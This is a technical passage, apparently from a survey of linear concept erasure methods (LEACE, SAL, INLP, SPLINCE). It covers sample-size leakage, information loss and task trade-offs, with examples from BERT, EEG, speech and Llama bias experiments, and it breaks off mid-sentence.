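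New inputs usually have no labels, so Singh and colleagues predict the labels. They predicted gender in biographies with a small neural network that was 96.8% accurate. They then trained a classifier to predict professions from the edited GPT-2 representations. The steering edit reduced the gender gap in true positive rates from 0.168 to 0.094, and LEACE reduced it to 0.093. Profession accuracy was 67.0% with both edits.

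Wrong label predictions break the guarantee of equal means. If the network is wrong equally often for both genders, the eraser fails to move 3.2% of the examples it should move and moves 3.2% of those it should leave in place. The remaining difference between the means is 6.4% of the original, and a linear probe can compensate for its small size with larger weights.

### Any function of the representation

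A translation based on a predicted label is a nonlinear function of the representation. EleutherAI derived the smallest edit when r may be any function of x, and calls it free-form LEACE. Let f(x) = E[Z | X = x] be the average concept value among examples with representation x. For one-hot labels, f(x) lists the probability of each class given x. Since r(x) is fixed once x is known, replacing Z by f(X) doesn't change its covariance with r(X):

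Cov(r(X), Z) = Cov(r(X), f(X)).

The problem is now the label-aware one with f(X) as the concept, and f(X) is available without a label. The solution is again a regression residual:

r(x) = x − Σ_XZ Σ_ff⁺(f(x) − E[Z]),

where Σ_ff is the covariance matrix of f(X). Uncertain class probabilities vary less than true labels do, so Σ_ff is smaller than Σ_ZZ and the formula makes a larger correction per unit of predicted probability. This compensates for the uncertainty and makes the true class means exactly equal.

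Ordinary LEACE has the same form, with the least-squares linear prediction of Z in place of f(x). If f is linear in x, free-form LEACE and ordinary LEACE are identical. If x determines the class, free-form LEACE makes the same edit as the label-aware eraser. In general, the size of its edit is between those of ordinary LEACE and the label-aware eraser, so it would be between 2.67 and 4.42 in the three-class example.

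Even in one dimension, a free-form nonlinear edit can change the data less than an affine eraser does and keep more information. Let X take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and let the concept be the sign of X. An affine eraser must map all four values to 0 because it has only one dimension to work with, and its mean squared edit is 2.5. The free-form edit subtracts the mean of each class, −1.5 or 1.5, and gives −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, with a mean squared edit of 2.25. The edited values carry no information about the sign, but they still show whether the original was the larger or the smaller value in its class.

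This method requires f, a conditional average that is hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions, whereas LEACE needs only means and covariances. An error in f leaves some covariance behind. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network on a large dataset to approximate f, but demonstrated the method only on a toy problem where f has an exact formula.

### Erasing through many layers

Researchers can compute those means and covariances in a single pass over the data. With one-hot labels, they can compute the class means and Σ_XZ from a count and a running sum of vectors for each class. LEACE also needs Σ_XX, which they can compute by also keeping a running d × d sum of products. For BERT, that matrix has about 590,000 entries regardless of the number of examples. The orthogonal projection and the label-aware edit don't need Σ_XX.

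An affine eraser also need not slow the model down. If the next operation is a linear layer that computes Ah + a, applying the eraser first gives APh + (Ab + a), which is another linear layer of the same size. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that the edit can therefore be built into the model's weights. They also add a strength β, which multiplies the term that LEACE subtracts from x. The remaining cross-covariance is (1 − β)Σ_XZ, so only β = 1 erases the concept. At β = 2, the cross-covariance keeps its original size but changes sign. In the three-class example, this would move the mean of class 1 from (2, 0, 0) to (−2, 0, 0), and a linear probe could still detect the concept.

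To remove a concept from a whole language model, *LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which applies an eraser to the input of every layer. It fits the first eraser, applies it, passes the edited vectors through the layer, and fits the second eraser to the result. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model may fail, because an edit in one layer changes the vectors that reach the next. Storing the vectors between layers took up to 500 GB in the paper's experiments. Recomputing them from the start for each layer avoids this storage, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

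In early tests, scrubbing with LEACE made the representations at certain layers of some models grow without limit until the model produced invalid numbers. This never happened with SAL, although SAL disturbed the models more on average. Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique one can lengthen a centred vector, because it fills the deleted coordinates with predictions. In the three-class example, LEACE changes (0, 0, 2) to (1, 0, 2), lengthening it from 2 to 2.24.

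The effect can be much larger when the deleted coordinates have a large scale. Suppose a deleted coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, the only retained coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The slope of the prediction is then 50. If an input has an unusual value of 10 in the retained coordinate, the edit replaces the deleted coordinate with 500, whatever its original value, and the next layer receives a vector unlike those it normally processes.

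On the data used for fitting, the average squared length cannot increase, since a least-squares prediction never varies more than the quantity it predicts. Growth must therefore come from inputs that differ from the fitting data or from numerical error. The remedy in *LEACE* compares the total variance before and after the edit, as calculated from Σ_XX. If the total has increased, it blends the LEACE matrix P with the orthogonal projection Q = I − UUᵀ:

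P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q,

with α between 0 and 1 chosen to restore the original total. With exact arithmetic and the covariance matrix used for fitting, the total would never increase, so the check mainly catches numerical problems. The paper reports that the blend stopped the divergence in practice.

The blend erases as fully as P or Q alone, because both send Σ_XZ to zero and so does any mixture of them. Its mean squared edit is never larger than Q's, because squared error is convex and P has the smallest possible mean squared edit. In the three-class example, an equal blend sets coordinate 1 to a quarter of coordinate 3, and the mean squared edit is 4.48.

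## Estimating the edit from a finite sample

The formulas so far use population means and covariances, which in practice researchers replace with averages over n labelled examples. Let μ̂_j be the sample mean of class j, μ̂ the sample mean of all examples, and p̂_j the share of the sample in class j. The sample cross-covariance matrix has columns p̂_j(μ̂_j − μ̂), and the fitted eraser sends them to zero. The proofs in *LEACE* also hold for the distribution that gives each of the n examples equal weight, so after erasure the class means on those examples are exactly equal and no linear probe beats a constant predictor on them.

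New examples follow the population, whose means differ from the sample's. Let ξ_j be the error in the estimated gap, so that μ̂_j − μ̂ = (μ_j − μ) + ξ_j. Since P sends the left-hand side to zero,

P(μ_j − μ) = −Pξ_j.

The gap that survives in the population is thus the estimation error after the same edit, with its sign reversed.

If each of the d coordinates has variance 1 within a class, the expected squared distance between the sample mean of n_j examples and the true mean is d/n_j. With BERT's 768 coordinates, that is a distance of about 0.39 for a class with 5,000 examples and 3.9 for a class with 50, so rare classes have the noisiest means. The error in each coordinate is small, but a linear probe can combine hundreds of these small differences.

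*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) estimates the gap between two class means that remains when the edit is estimated from a finite sample. If the true gap is much larger than the noise, the remaining squared gap is about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of dimensions, and p is the share of one class. For 10,000 examples in 768 dimensions, this is 0.31 with balanced classes and 1.6 if one class makes up 5% of the sample.

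### Noise alone raises the rank

Suppose we assign each example one of k labels at random. The population means of the classes are then equal, so Σ_XZ is zero and there is nothing to erase. But the sample means differ by chance, and with continuous data and enough examples, these differences almost surely span k − 1 dimensions (or all d, if that is fewer). An eraser fitted to 400 random classes would therefore delete 399 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while one fitted to a random real-valued label would delete one.

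Shuffling the true labels among the examples reproduces this situation while keeping the class sizes the same. An eraser fitted to the shuffled labels shows how much damage comes from deleting that many dimensions, regardless of the concept. The astronomy study described earlier used such a control.

Shuffling the labels also shows how strong an association can appear by chance. For each direction that the eraser deletes, one can compute the correlation between a combination of the coordinates of X and a combination of the label columns. With 10,000 examples, 768 dimensions and 18 random classes, random-matrix theory predicts 17 sample correlations between about 0.24 and 0.32, although the true ones are all zero, so a correlation of 0.3 in such a sample would not be evidence of a real association. If each speaker or document contributes many examples with the same label, one should shuffle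 whole speakers or documents, because shuffling single examples would average away much of the variation between them and understate the noise.

### An exact result for two sources

Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a two-class difference remains on new data in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*. Their classes are two sources of the same kind of data, such as two recording devices. The mean representations of the two sources differ by a shift δ = θu, where θ is the length of the shift and u is a unit vector in its unknown direction. Within each source, the representations are normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction.

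To estimate u, a researcher records the same content on both devices N times and takes the difference within each pair. These differences are independent and normal, with mean δ and variance s² in every direction. The signal-to-noise ratio of the whole sample is

κ = Nθ²/s².

The researcher then chooses one linear map and applies it to both sources. The residual is the fraction of the squared separation between the sources that remains after the edit. The remaining separation is measured relative to the spread of the edited data, so shrinking a direction without deleting it does not lower the residual. If the map deletes a single direction w, the residual is 1 − (u·w)², the squared sine of the angle between w and the true direction u.

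Mean projection deletes the direction of the average difference. Rotate the axes so that u is the first one, and measure the average difference in units of its own noise. It is then (√κ + Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_d), where the Z_i are independent standard normal variables, and the residual is

(Z₂² + … + Z_d²) / ((√κ + Z₁)² + Z₂² + … + Z_d²).

The numerator has mean d − 1 and the denominator has mean d + κ. The exact expected value of the ratio is

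(d − 1) E[1/(d + 2J)],

where J is a Poisson variable with mean κ/2. This value lies between (d − 1)/(d + κ) and d/(d + κ), so d/(d + κ) is a very close approximation in high dimensions.

No linear map with the same budget has a lower worst-case expected residual than deleting the direction of the average difference. The budget is a mean squared edit of 1 on centred data, just enough to delete one direction. The proof starts by treating all directions u as equally likely. Given the data, u most probably points along the average difference, and all directions perpendicular to it are equally likely, so deleting the average difference is the best choice. The expected residual after this deletion is the same for every u, so it is also the best choice in the worst case. SAL and LEACE delete the same direction and so leave the same residual.

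With d = 256 and κ = 128, about 0.665 of the squared separation remains, although a standard test detects the shift with probability 0.999. Detection requires κ well above √d, here 16, because the test only checks whether the average difference is longer than noise would make it. Removing a fixed share of the shift, however, requires κ comparable to d. With d = 64 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 per pair, 63 pairs reduce the expected residual to one half and 190 reduce it to one quarter.

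For two unpaired classes with n examples each, κ = nθ²/2. If the class means are one standard deviation apart in 768 dimensions, reducing the residual to 10% takes about 13,800 examples per class.

Removing more directions hardly helps, because each further direction removes on average only 1/(d − 1) of the separation that the first one left. In a simulation with 32 dimensions and 32 pairs, the lower limit on the fraction of separation left fell from 0.49 with one direction removed to 0.44 with four. One round of INLP left 0.69 of the separation, and mean projection left 0.50. R-LACE came close to the limit.

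### More recordings or more people

Aimoldin and colleagues tested the theory on a public dataset in which a clinical recorder and a wearable headband simultaneously measured the brain waves (EEG) of 100 people as they slept. Each 30 seconds of one sleep stage gave a pair of data points, one per device, each made up of 118 numbers describing the signal's strength at different frequencies. The researchers excluded poor recordings, which left 85 people. They fitted the erasers on people from a group of 43 and measured the remaining difference between the devices on the other 42, repeating this for 20 random splits.

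The difference between the devices varies from person to person. Let Σ_b be the covariance of this variation and Σ_w the covariance of the noise among one person's recordings. With P people and n pairs from each, the average difference has the noise covariance

(Σ_b + Σ_w/n)/P.

More recordings per person shrink only the second term, so shrinking the first requires more people. With 128 pairs from one person, 69% of the squared shift remained after erasure. With data from four people, about half remained, and with data from 32 people, 12.5% did. With eight pairs from each of eight people, a test detected the shift in 97% of draws, but half of it remained after erasure.

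With estimates from the first group alone, the theory predicted the residual in the second group with a typical error of 0.016. The variances in Σ_w summed to about 11 times those in Σ_b. If recruiting a person costs as much as recording 100 pairs, the best number of pairs per person is √(100 × 11), or about 33, which takes 17 minutes of sleep. The same 85 people appear in all 20 splits, so the results show less about how the numbers would vary with other participants.

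### Erasers tested on fresh data

Two papers from earlier in 2026 measured such leakage in experiments. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) drew vectors of 1,024 independent standard normal numbers and labelled each by the sign of its first coordinate. They fitted mean projection on one set of vectors, trained a logistic probe on 2,000 others and tested it on a further 2,000. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The last column applies d/(d + κ) to their design.

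| Examples used to fit the eraser | Probe AUROC | Predicted share of the squared gap left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.754 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.683 | 45% |
| 4,000 | 0.622 | 29% |
| 8,000 | 0.572 | 17% |

Deleting the first coordinate, which is the true direction, gave an AUROC of 0.499. The concept occupies only one dimension here, so a probe that succeeds after a one-dimensional erasure doesn't prove that the model also stores the concept elsewhere.

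Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern in V-JEPA2, a video model, when they erased information about whether a hand was touching an object. On one dataset, the probe's AUROC after LEACE fell from 0.876 to 0.647 as the fitting sample grew from 100 to 6,000 examples. On another, it fell from 0.927 to 0.626 as the sample grew from 100 to 4,000.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, also used separate datasets to fit the eraser, train a linear probe and test the probe. The table gives the probe's accuracy.

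| Concept and model | Before erasure | After LEACE | Most common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BERT | 99.1% | 58.6% | 53.5% |
| Profession (28 classes), BERT | 74.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Gender, BERT fine-tuned on professions | 96.1% | 68.5% | 53.5% |
| Profession, BERT fine-tuned on professions | 84.1% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Speech sound (39 classes), HuBERT | 87.8% | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| Speaker (40 classes), HuBERT | 79.9% | 54.4% | 2.7% |

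SAL left almost the same accuracy as LEACE in every row, as one would expect from erasers that delete the same dimensions.

The speech results mix sampling noise with differences between speakers, because the eraser and the probe used recordings of different people. For speaker identity, the classes also differed, and an eraser fitted to one group of 40 speakers need not equalise the means of another 40. When Naowarat and colleagues fitted the eraser on the probe's own training data, accuracy fell to 2.7%, exactly the share of the most common speaker. When they fitted it on 1,172 speakers but still deleted 40 dimensions, accuracy was 39.7%.

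The 39 speech sounds stayed the same throughout, and five hours of speech give a very large number of vectors. But those vectors came from only 40 people, so the number of speakers may limit the eraser, as the number of sleepers did in the EEG data.

### What carries over to many classes

A multiclass eraser deletes the sample difference between every pair of classes, plus other directions. Deleting more directions never increases the residual for a given pair. If every class is normal with variance 1 in all directions, the two-source result therefore gives an upper bound for each pair. Let θ_ij be the distance between the means of classes i and j, and let

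κ_ij = θ_ij² / (1/n_i + 1/n_j).

The expected residual for the pair is then at most d/(d + κ_ij). With 768 dimensions and class means four standard deviations apart, this bound is 2% for two classes with 5,000 examples each, and 49% if one of them has only 50.

No matching lower bound exists when there are many classes. Aimoldin and colleagues list shifts in several directions and data from more than two sources as open problems. It's also unknown how the leftover differences between pairs of classes combine in a probe that separates all the classes at once.

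For a real-valued concept, a rough version of the calculation replaces κ with nR², where R² is the share of the concept's variance that a linear probe can explain in the population. If R² is 0.05, an edit estimated from 10,000 examples in 768 dimensions would leave about 60% of it. This approximation assumes a weak relationship and is not a theorem.

### Remedies and their price

Covariance shrinkage makes LEACE more stable. LEACE needs Σ_XX, and in a small sample some coordinates seem to predict others much better than they really do. Shrinkage replaces the sample matrix with

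(1 − λ)Σ̂_XX + λvI,

where v is the average variance of the coordinates and λ lies between 0 and 1. Jin and colleagues use a standard formula that chooses λ from the data. The sample class means still become equal, because whitening with any invertible matrix leads to an eraser that sends the sample cross-covariance to zero. For the same reason, shrinkage doesn't reduce the leakage on new data. The eraser deletes the same dimensions and only fills them with more cautious predictions. At λ = 1 the predictions disappear and LEACE becomes the orthogonal projection. The price is a larger edit on the fitting data and a result that depends on the units of the coordinates.

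Raising very small eigenvalues of Σ̂_XX to a minimum value has a similar effect. Setting them to zero is riskier because the edit then ignores those directions, and any class difference along them remains even in the fitting data.

Label-aware edits need another kind of shrinkage. Subtracting the estimated shift from one source leaves d/κ of the squared separation on average, which is more than the original if κ is less than d. Multiplying the estimate by κ/(d + κ) before subtracting it lowers this fraction to d/(d + κ), about what an eraser leaves. In the EEG data, with eight pairs per person, subtracting the raw estimate was worse than making no edit when the estimate came from fewer than 12 people.

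To avoid removing dimensions because of noise, one can set a threshold and delete only the directions whose correlation with the labels exceeds the largest value found with shuffled labels, about 0.32 in the earlier example. The truncated edit no longer guarantees linear guardedness, even on the fitting data, but it may remove almost as much of the true difference between classes. Suppose a class has 50 of the 10,000 examples and its mean lies one standard deviation from the mean of the rest. This difference is too weak to stand out from the noise, so the threshold leaves it in place. Deleting its estimated direction would remove a dimension and still leave about 94% of the squared gap between the true means.

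Merging rare classes gives each remaining class more examples and lowers the rank, but the eraser then equalises only the mean of the merged class. In the earlier three-class example, an orthogonal eraser fitted after merging classes 2 and 3 would delete only coordinate 1, so the means of those two classes would still differ. Merging is therefore safest for classes whose means are already close, or whose differences don't need hiding.

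A probe trained on the data used to fit the eraser can't show whether any of these remedies worked. After mean projection, a logistic probe trained on the same examples learns zero weights, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 even on a separate test set. The probe must be trained and tested on new examples, from people, speakers or videos not used to fit the eraser, which leaves less data for the eraser. Jin and colleagues repeated their split five times, with different videos in each role. The probe must also estimate the leftover direction from its own limited sample, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out, so it usually detects less of the concept than remains.

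## Why each added dimension puts other information at risk

Erasing a concept can damage other information in the representation, even when the population means and covariances are known exactly. A linear model that uses the representation for another task can lose information that refitting cannot recover. A downstream model that isn't refitted can lose more, because its inputs no longer resemble those it was trained on.

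### The linear features that survive

Some erasers, including LEACE and full-rank SAL, apply a matrix P whose null space is exactly the column space of Σ_XZ. A linear reader with weights a then computes a·Px, which equals u·x for u = Pᵀa. Because P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero, u is perpendicular to all of them, so the feature u·X has zero covariance with the concept Z. The possible vectors u form a space of dimension d − r, the rank of P. The space of all vectors perpendicular to the columns of Σ_XZ has the same dimension, so the two spaces are equal. The reader can therefore use exactly the linear features that are uncorrelated with Z.

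This is why a linear reader refitted without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions whichever such eraser is applied. Holstege and colleagues prove this for losses with a unique minimum.

If P is also a projection, the surviving features keep their exact values, because the edit then moves each centred vector only along the columns of Σ_XZ, which doesn't change u·x.

A feature correlated with the concept Z loses part of its variance. This part can be found by fitting a least-squares probe for Z and regressing the feature on the probe's outputs. The part that the regression explains is uncorrelated with every surviving feature, so no linear predictor can recover any of it. The remainder is uncorrelated with Z and survives. The share of variance lost is therefore the R² of this regression.

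For a concept Z that is a single number, a feature whose correlation with Z is ρ loses ρ²/R_Z² of its variance, where R_Z² is the R² of the probe for Z. With ρ = 0.3, the feature loses 10% if the representation encodes Z well (R_Z² = 0.9) and 90% if it encodes Z poorly (R_Z² = 0.1). The loss is larger in the second case because less of the representation covaries with Z, so a feature with the same correlation must account for more of the part that does.

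### What "unrelated" has to mean

The safe features are the linear features uncorrelated with every column of Z. For one-hot labels, this means the feature has the same average in every class. Suppose a researcher erases part of speech and wants to keep a linear feature that tracks word length. If the only classes were nouns and verbs, their average lengths might be equal. With 18 classes, including articles and prepositions, the averages can't all be equal. Each class adds a condition the feature must meet, and regressing the feature on more probe outputs never lowers the R².

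Erasing a concept can remove task information even when the concept and the task label are independent. Suppose the task label T and the concept Z are independent, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the representation X is the single number T + Z. X covaries with Z, so the eraser deletes it, and T is lost too. If X had a second coordinate equal to T, the task information would survive in full. Whether the task survives depends on whether the best linear prediction of T from X is correlated with Z, and therefore on how the model stores T and Z.

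The risk also depends on the dataset. If most professors in the fitting data are men, features that identify professors covary with gender, and erasing gender damages those features even if profession and gender are unrelated in the population where the model will be used.

As a baseline, a feature whose direction in the whitened space is chosen uniformly at random loses r/d of its variance on average. The table gives this share for BERT's 768 dimensions. The last column gives the square root of the share, which is a typical value for the correlation between the feature and its best prediction from the probe's outputs.

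| Classes | Dimensions deleted (r) | Average share lost (r/d) | Typical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.13% | 0.04 |
| 18 | 17 | 2.2% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 99 | 12.9% | 0.36 |

INLP deleted 360 directions to erase the 18 parts of speech, which would remove 47% of a random feature. Useful features are not random, and a task related to the concept can lose far more information than the table shows.

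The rapid growth with the number of classes comes from restricting the eraser to affine maps. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the corresponding limit for edits of any form that make the output independent of the concept label Z. It assumes that the representation X takes finitely many values, each belonging to only one class. Such an edit can keep at most H(X|Z) bits of information about X, where H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X once Z is known. The unavoidable loss is therefore the entropy of the label, which is at most log₂ k bits for k classes. This maximum is 1 bit for two classes, 4.2 for 18 and 6.6 for 100.

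In the earlier example with the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, the free-form edit reaches this limit. X carries 2 bits, one of which is the sign, and the edit kept the other. An affine eraser had to map all four values to 0. An edit that reaches the limit exists when the class distributions are rearrangements of one another, as they are here. When they are not, the paper's method still removes the concept completely but keeps less of the other information.

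### The size of the smallest edit

The size of the edit also matters for a fixed downstream model. In the notation of the LEACE formula, the smallest mean squared edit is the trace of ΠΣ_XX (the sum of its diagonal entries), where Π projects onto the column space of WΣ_XZ.

Adding a coordinate to the concept cannot reduce this minimum. Any eraser that removes the covariance with the longer list of coordinates also removes it with the shorter list, so the best eraser for the shorter list does at least as well. The minimum stays the same if the new column of Σ_XZ is a linear combination of the old ones.

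If X has the same variance σ² in every direction and its coordinates are uncorrelated, then Σ_XX = σ²I. The trace of Π is its rank r, so

label-free edit = rσ².

The total variance of the representation is dσ², so the eraser removes a fraction r/d of it. The strength of the relationship between X and Z doesn't appear in the formula.

It does affect how much the label-aware edit changes X, which depends on the canonical correlations between X and Z. The first, ρ₁, is the largest correlation between a linear combination of the coordinates of X and a linear combination of the coordinates of Z. The second, ρ₂, is the largest correlation among combinations that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until no correlation is left. Exactly r canonical correlations are nonzero, and they are the nonzero singular values of Σ_XZ after whitening both X and Z.

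The label-aware edit subtracts only what a regression on Z explains. Along the i-th direction this is a share ρᵢ² of the variance, so

label-aware edit = σ²(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_r²).

Since no correlation exceeds 1, this is at most rσ². In the medical example, where the correlations are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, the label-free edit would give 4σ² and the label-aware edit 1.67σ² if the variances were equal.

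The difference is greatest for faint concepts. If two equally common classes have means 0.2σ apart, then ρ₁² = 0.01. The label-aware edit makes a mean squared change of 0.01σ², while an eraser makes one of σ², a hundred times as large. For 100 classes whose 99 canonical correlations are all 0.1, the mean squared changes are 0.99σ² and 99σ².

When the variances are unequal, the mean squared change from label-free erasure also depends on which directions the concept occupies. It lies between the sum of the r smallest and the sum of the r largest eigenvalues of Σ_XX.

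### What a fixed model loses

LEACE minimises the mean squared edit under every weighting of directions, including one that counts only the direction of a reader's weights. It therefore changes the output of every fixed linear reader as little as possible in mean square. In the three-class example, suppose the target is x₁ + x₃, with variance 5. A reader with weights (1, 0, 1) predicts it perfectly before the edit. LEACE turns the vector into (0.5x₃, 0, x₃), so the reader outputs 1.5x₃ and has a mean squared error of 2.75. The orthogonal projection gives (0, 0, x₃), so the reader outputs x₃ and has a mean squared error of 3.

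Refitting brings the error to 2.75 after either edit, but with LEACE the error is already 2.75 before refitting. Refitting is unnecessary after LEACE for any linear predictor fitted by least squares to the original data. Such a predictor's output is the best linear prediction of the target from X. LEACE replaces that output with the best linear prediction of it from the surviving features, which is also the best linear prediction of the target from those features.

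This result requires a linear reader, squared error and data like those used for fitting. Only an approximate version applies to later layers of a neural network. *LEACE* points out that, for small edits, a squared distance with suitable weights approximates any measure of how far the edit moves a vector. Deleting r dimensions may be too large an edit for this approximation to hold.

Holstege and colleagues measured both kinds of loss on biographies from 28 professions. They fine-tuned BERT to predict the profession, erased gender before the last layer, and either left that layer fixed or refitted it. SPLINCE, in the last row, is their own method.

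| Edit | Accuracy with last layer fixed | Accuracy with last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31% | 81.55% |
| SAL | 78.35% | 81.47% |
| LEACE | 81.07% | 81.62% |
| SPLINCE | 81.11% | 81.64% |

With the last layer fixed, SAL lost about three points and the other two methods lost almost nothing. After refitting, the differences were far smaller than the standard errors of about one point. Here, deleting a single dimension did not measurably hurt task performance, and SAL's loss came from what it put in place of that dimension.

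The choice of projection also matters when the refitted reader has a penalty on large weights. Erasers with the same null space can scale the same feature differently. If a feature varies little in the edited vectors, the reader needs a large weight to use it, which the penalty discourages.

### SPLINCE: preserving the covariance with a task

SPLINCE, also spelled SPLICE, uses this freedom to protect a task that the researcher names in advance. The name stands for simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation. Let T be the task label, which may be a class, a number or a vector, and Σ_XT its cross-covariance with the representation. SPLINCE is the smallest edit that satisfies

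PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XT = Σ_XT.

To construct it, whiten the data and divide the space into three parts. The concept subspace is the column space of WΣ_XZ, the task subspace is the column space of WΣ_XT, and the third part contains everything perpendicular to both. P sends the concept subspace to zero, leaves the other two unchanged, and is then unwhitened. In matrix form,

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW,

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning everything perpendicular to the concept subspace, and those of V span the task subspace and the third part together. For uncentred data, the constant b = μ − Pμ again preserves the mean. If the concept and task subspaces are perpendicular after whitening, LEACE already preserves the task covariance and the two methods coincide. Holstege and colleagues note that being perpendicular before whitening is not enough.

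P can't both delete a direction and preserve it, so the concept and task subspaces can share only the zero vector. If these subspaces have dimensions r and q in a d-dimensional space, this requires r + q ≤ d. For example, if a concept with 100 classes takes up 99 of 768 dimensions, q can be at most 669.

Well before that limit, SPLINCE can become expensive. For a task with a single number as its label, let c² be the share of the variance of the task probe's output that the r concept outputs explain. With equal variances σ², the mean squared edit is

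σ²(r − 1 + 1/(1 − c²)).

If c is 0, this is rσ², as for LEACE. For a concept with r = 1, it is 5.3σ² at c = 0.9 and 50σ² at c = 0.99. Adding a concept column never lowers c², because the regression gains another predictor. Each added dimension therefore tends to bring the task closer to c² = 1, where no such edit exists.

In the three-class example, only one dimension survives, so SPLINCE must map every vector to a multiple of the target's covariance with the representation. For the target x₁ + x₃, that covariance is (3.5, 0, 1.5), the edited vector is (2.33x₃, 0, x₃), and the mean squared edit is 7.78, compared with 4.42 for LEACE. For x₁ − 0.4x₃, the covariance is (2.8, 0, 0.1), the edited vector is (28x₃, 0, x₃), and the mean squared edit is about 761. For x₁ − 0.5x₃, the combination that a linear probe uses to recognise class 1, the covariance is (2.75, 0, 0). This lies inside the concept's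 column space, so SPLINCE has no solution.

The large edits occur because SPLINCE keeps the covariance with the task at its original size using fewer features, so it has to enlarge the ones that remain. For a single-number task and a fixed least-squares reader, the output is the LEACE output divided by 1 − c². In the example with target x₁ + x₃, the reader outputs 3.33x₃ instead of 1.5x₃ and has an error of 6.11, more than the 5 it would get by always guessing the mean. Refitting the reader brings the error back to 2.75. Preserving covariance therefore does not necessarily preserve accuracy, and any advantage over LEACE must come from a penalty on weights, a nonlinear model, a different loss or a change in the data.

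### Where SPLINCE helps and where it fails

In one experiment, Holstege and colleagues used BERT to predict whether a biography described a professor, with gender as the concept to erase. They varied the training sample so that gender matched the label (male for professors, female for others) in 50% to 90% of cases, and tested on data without this association. They refitted the last layer with a penalty on the squared weights. As the association in the training data grew, SPLINCE became more accurate than LEACE and SAL, overall and on the worst combination of gender and profession. At 90%, LEACE retained 7% of the squared length of the task covariance and SAL 0.1%, whereas SPLINCE retained all of it by design.

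Reducing the penalty made the difference between the methods indistinguishable from zero, as the theorem on refitted readers predicts. SPLINCE's amplification probably helps a penalised reader because an enlarged feature needs only small weights.

A similar test had three classes to erase: English, German and French. The task was to recognise toxic comments, and in the most extreme sample 1,500 of the 1,666 toxic comments were in English. SPLINCE again did better as the association grew. But r was at most 2 and the task had only two classes, so this test is far from the dimensions at which overlap becomes hard to avoid.

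The next experiment erased a real-valued concept from Llama language models without refitting the last layer. Each profession had a stereotype score, high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". SPLINCE had to remove covariance with the stereotype score and preserve covariance with the factual score. Holstege and colleagues then measured the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds that the model continued a sentence with "he" instead of "she", where a factor of 1 means no effect.

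All three methods reduced the stereotype factor from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.79 and 0.88. The table gives the factual factor.

| Model | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE kept the factual factor higher than the other methods did, but in the two Llama 2 models it raised the factor well above its original value. Editing the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B raised it to 78.2. The edited models respond more strongly to factual gender than the originals, which fits the amplification in the formula. This is a side effect in an experiment that aims to remove one concept and leave everything else alone.

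The same thing happens in photographs of faces. Holstege and colleagues used SPLINCE to erase smiling from the pixels while preserving the pixels' covariance with wearing glasses, in a sample where the two labels matched 90% of the time. SPLINCE darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and tended to lighten it for people without them.

SPLINCE gave mixed results on a task with many classes. In the WinoBias dataset, a model must work out which of two professions a pronoun refers to, and half of the sentences go against gender stereotypes. The concept was whether a sentence follows the stereotype, and the task label was the correct profession out of 40. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than LEACE and SAL did in two of three Llama models when applied at the last layer. But performance fell as it was applied to more layers of Llama 2 7B. The SPLINCE paper suggests that the 40 columns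 of the task covariance may be the reason, since each adds a constraint that takes priority over keeping the edit small. The paper also acknowledges that it has no theory of when preserving task covariance should beat LEACE.

### Why global erasure conflicts with a related task

SPLINCE still requires equal means over the whole population. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* argues that this requirement is wrong when the task is associated with the concept. Its main example is a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which treats the condition. In the data, 88% of images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The difference, β = 0.77, measures the association.

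Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with pneumothorax and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. The score then averages 0.88 among images with a tube and 0.11 among those without. Linear guardedness rules out this difference, even though the difference gives no information about treatment beyond what the diagnosis gives.

The theorem makes this general. Let T and Z both have two values, and let β be the difference between the shares with T = 1 in the two groups of Z. Suppose that, in both groups of Z, a linear score averages g₁ over examples with T = 1 and g₀ over examples with T = 0. Its overall averages in the two groups then differ by β(g₁ − g₀). If β is not zero, global linear guardedness requires g₁ = g₀, so the score has the same average for both task labels. Therefore, if a globally guarded representation still separates the task labels linearly, some linear score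 must reveal Z among examples with the same label.

SPLINCE can't avoid this conflict, because it preserves the linear task signal by design. Making the edited vectors completely independent of Z doesn't avoid it either. The paper proves that if these vectors still carry information about T, they must reveal something about Z to anyone who knows T.

The cost to the task falls mainly on certain comparisons. If the gap between the score's averages for the two task labels is 1 in both groups of Z, equalising the group averages requires lowering the scores of images with a tube by 0.77 relative to the rest. A treated pneumothorax then scores only 0.23 above a healthy image without a tube. If scores are normal with the same variance in all four groups, and the labels are Δ standard deviations apart within each group of Z, the AUROC for such comparisons is

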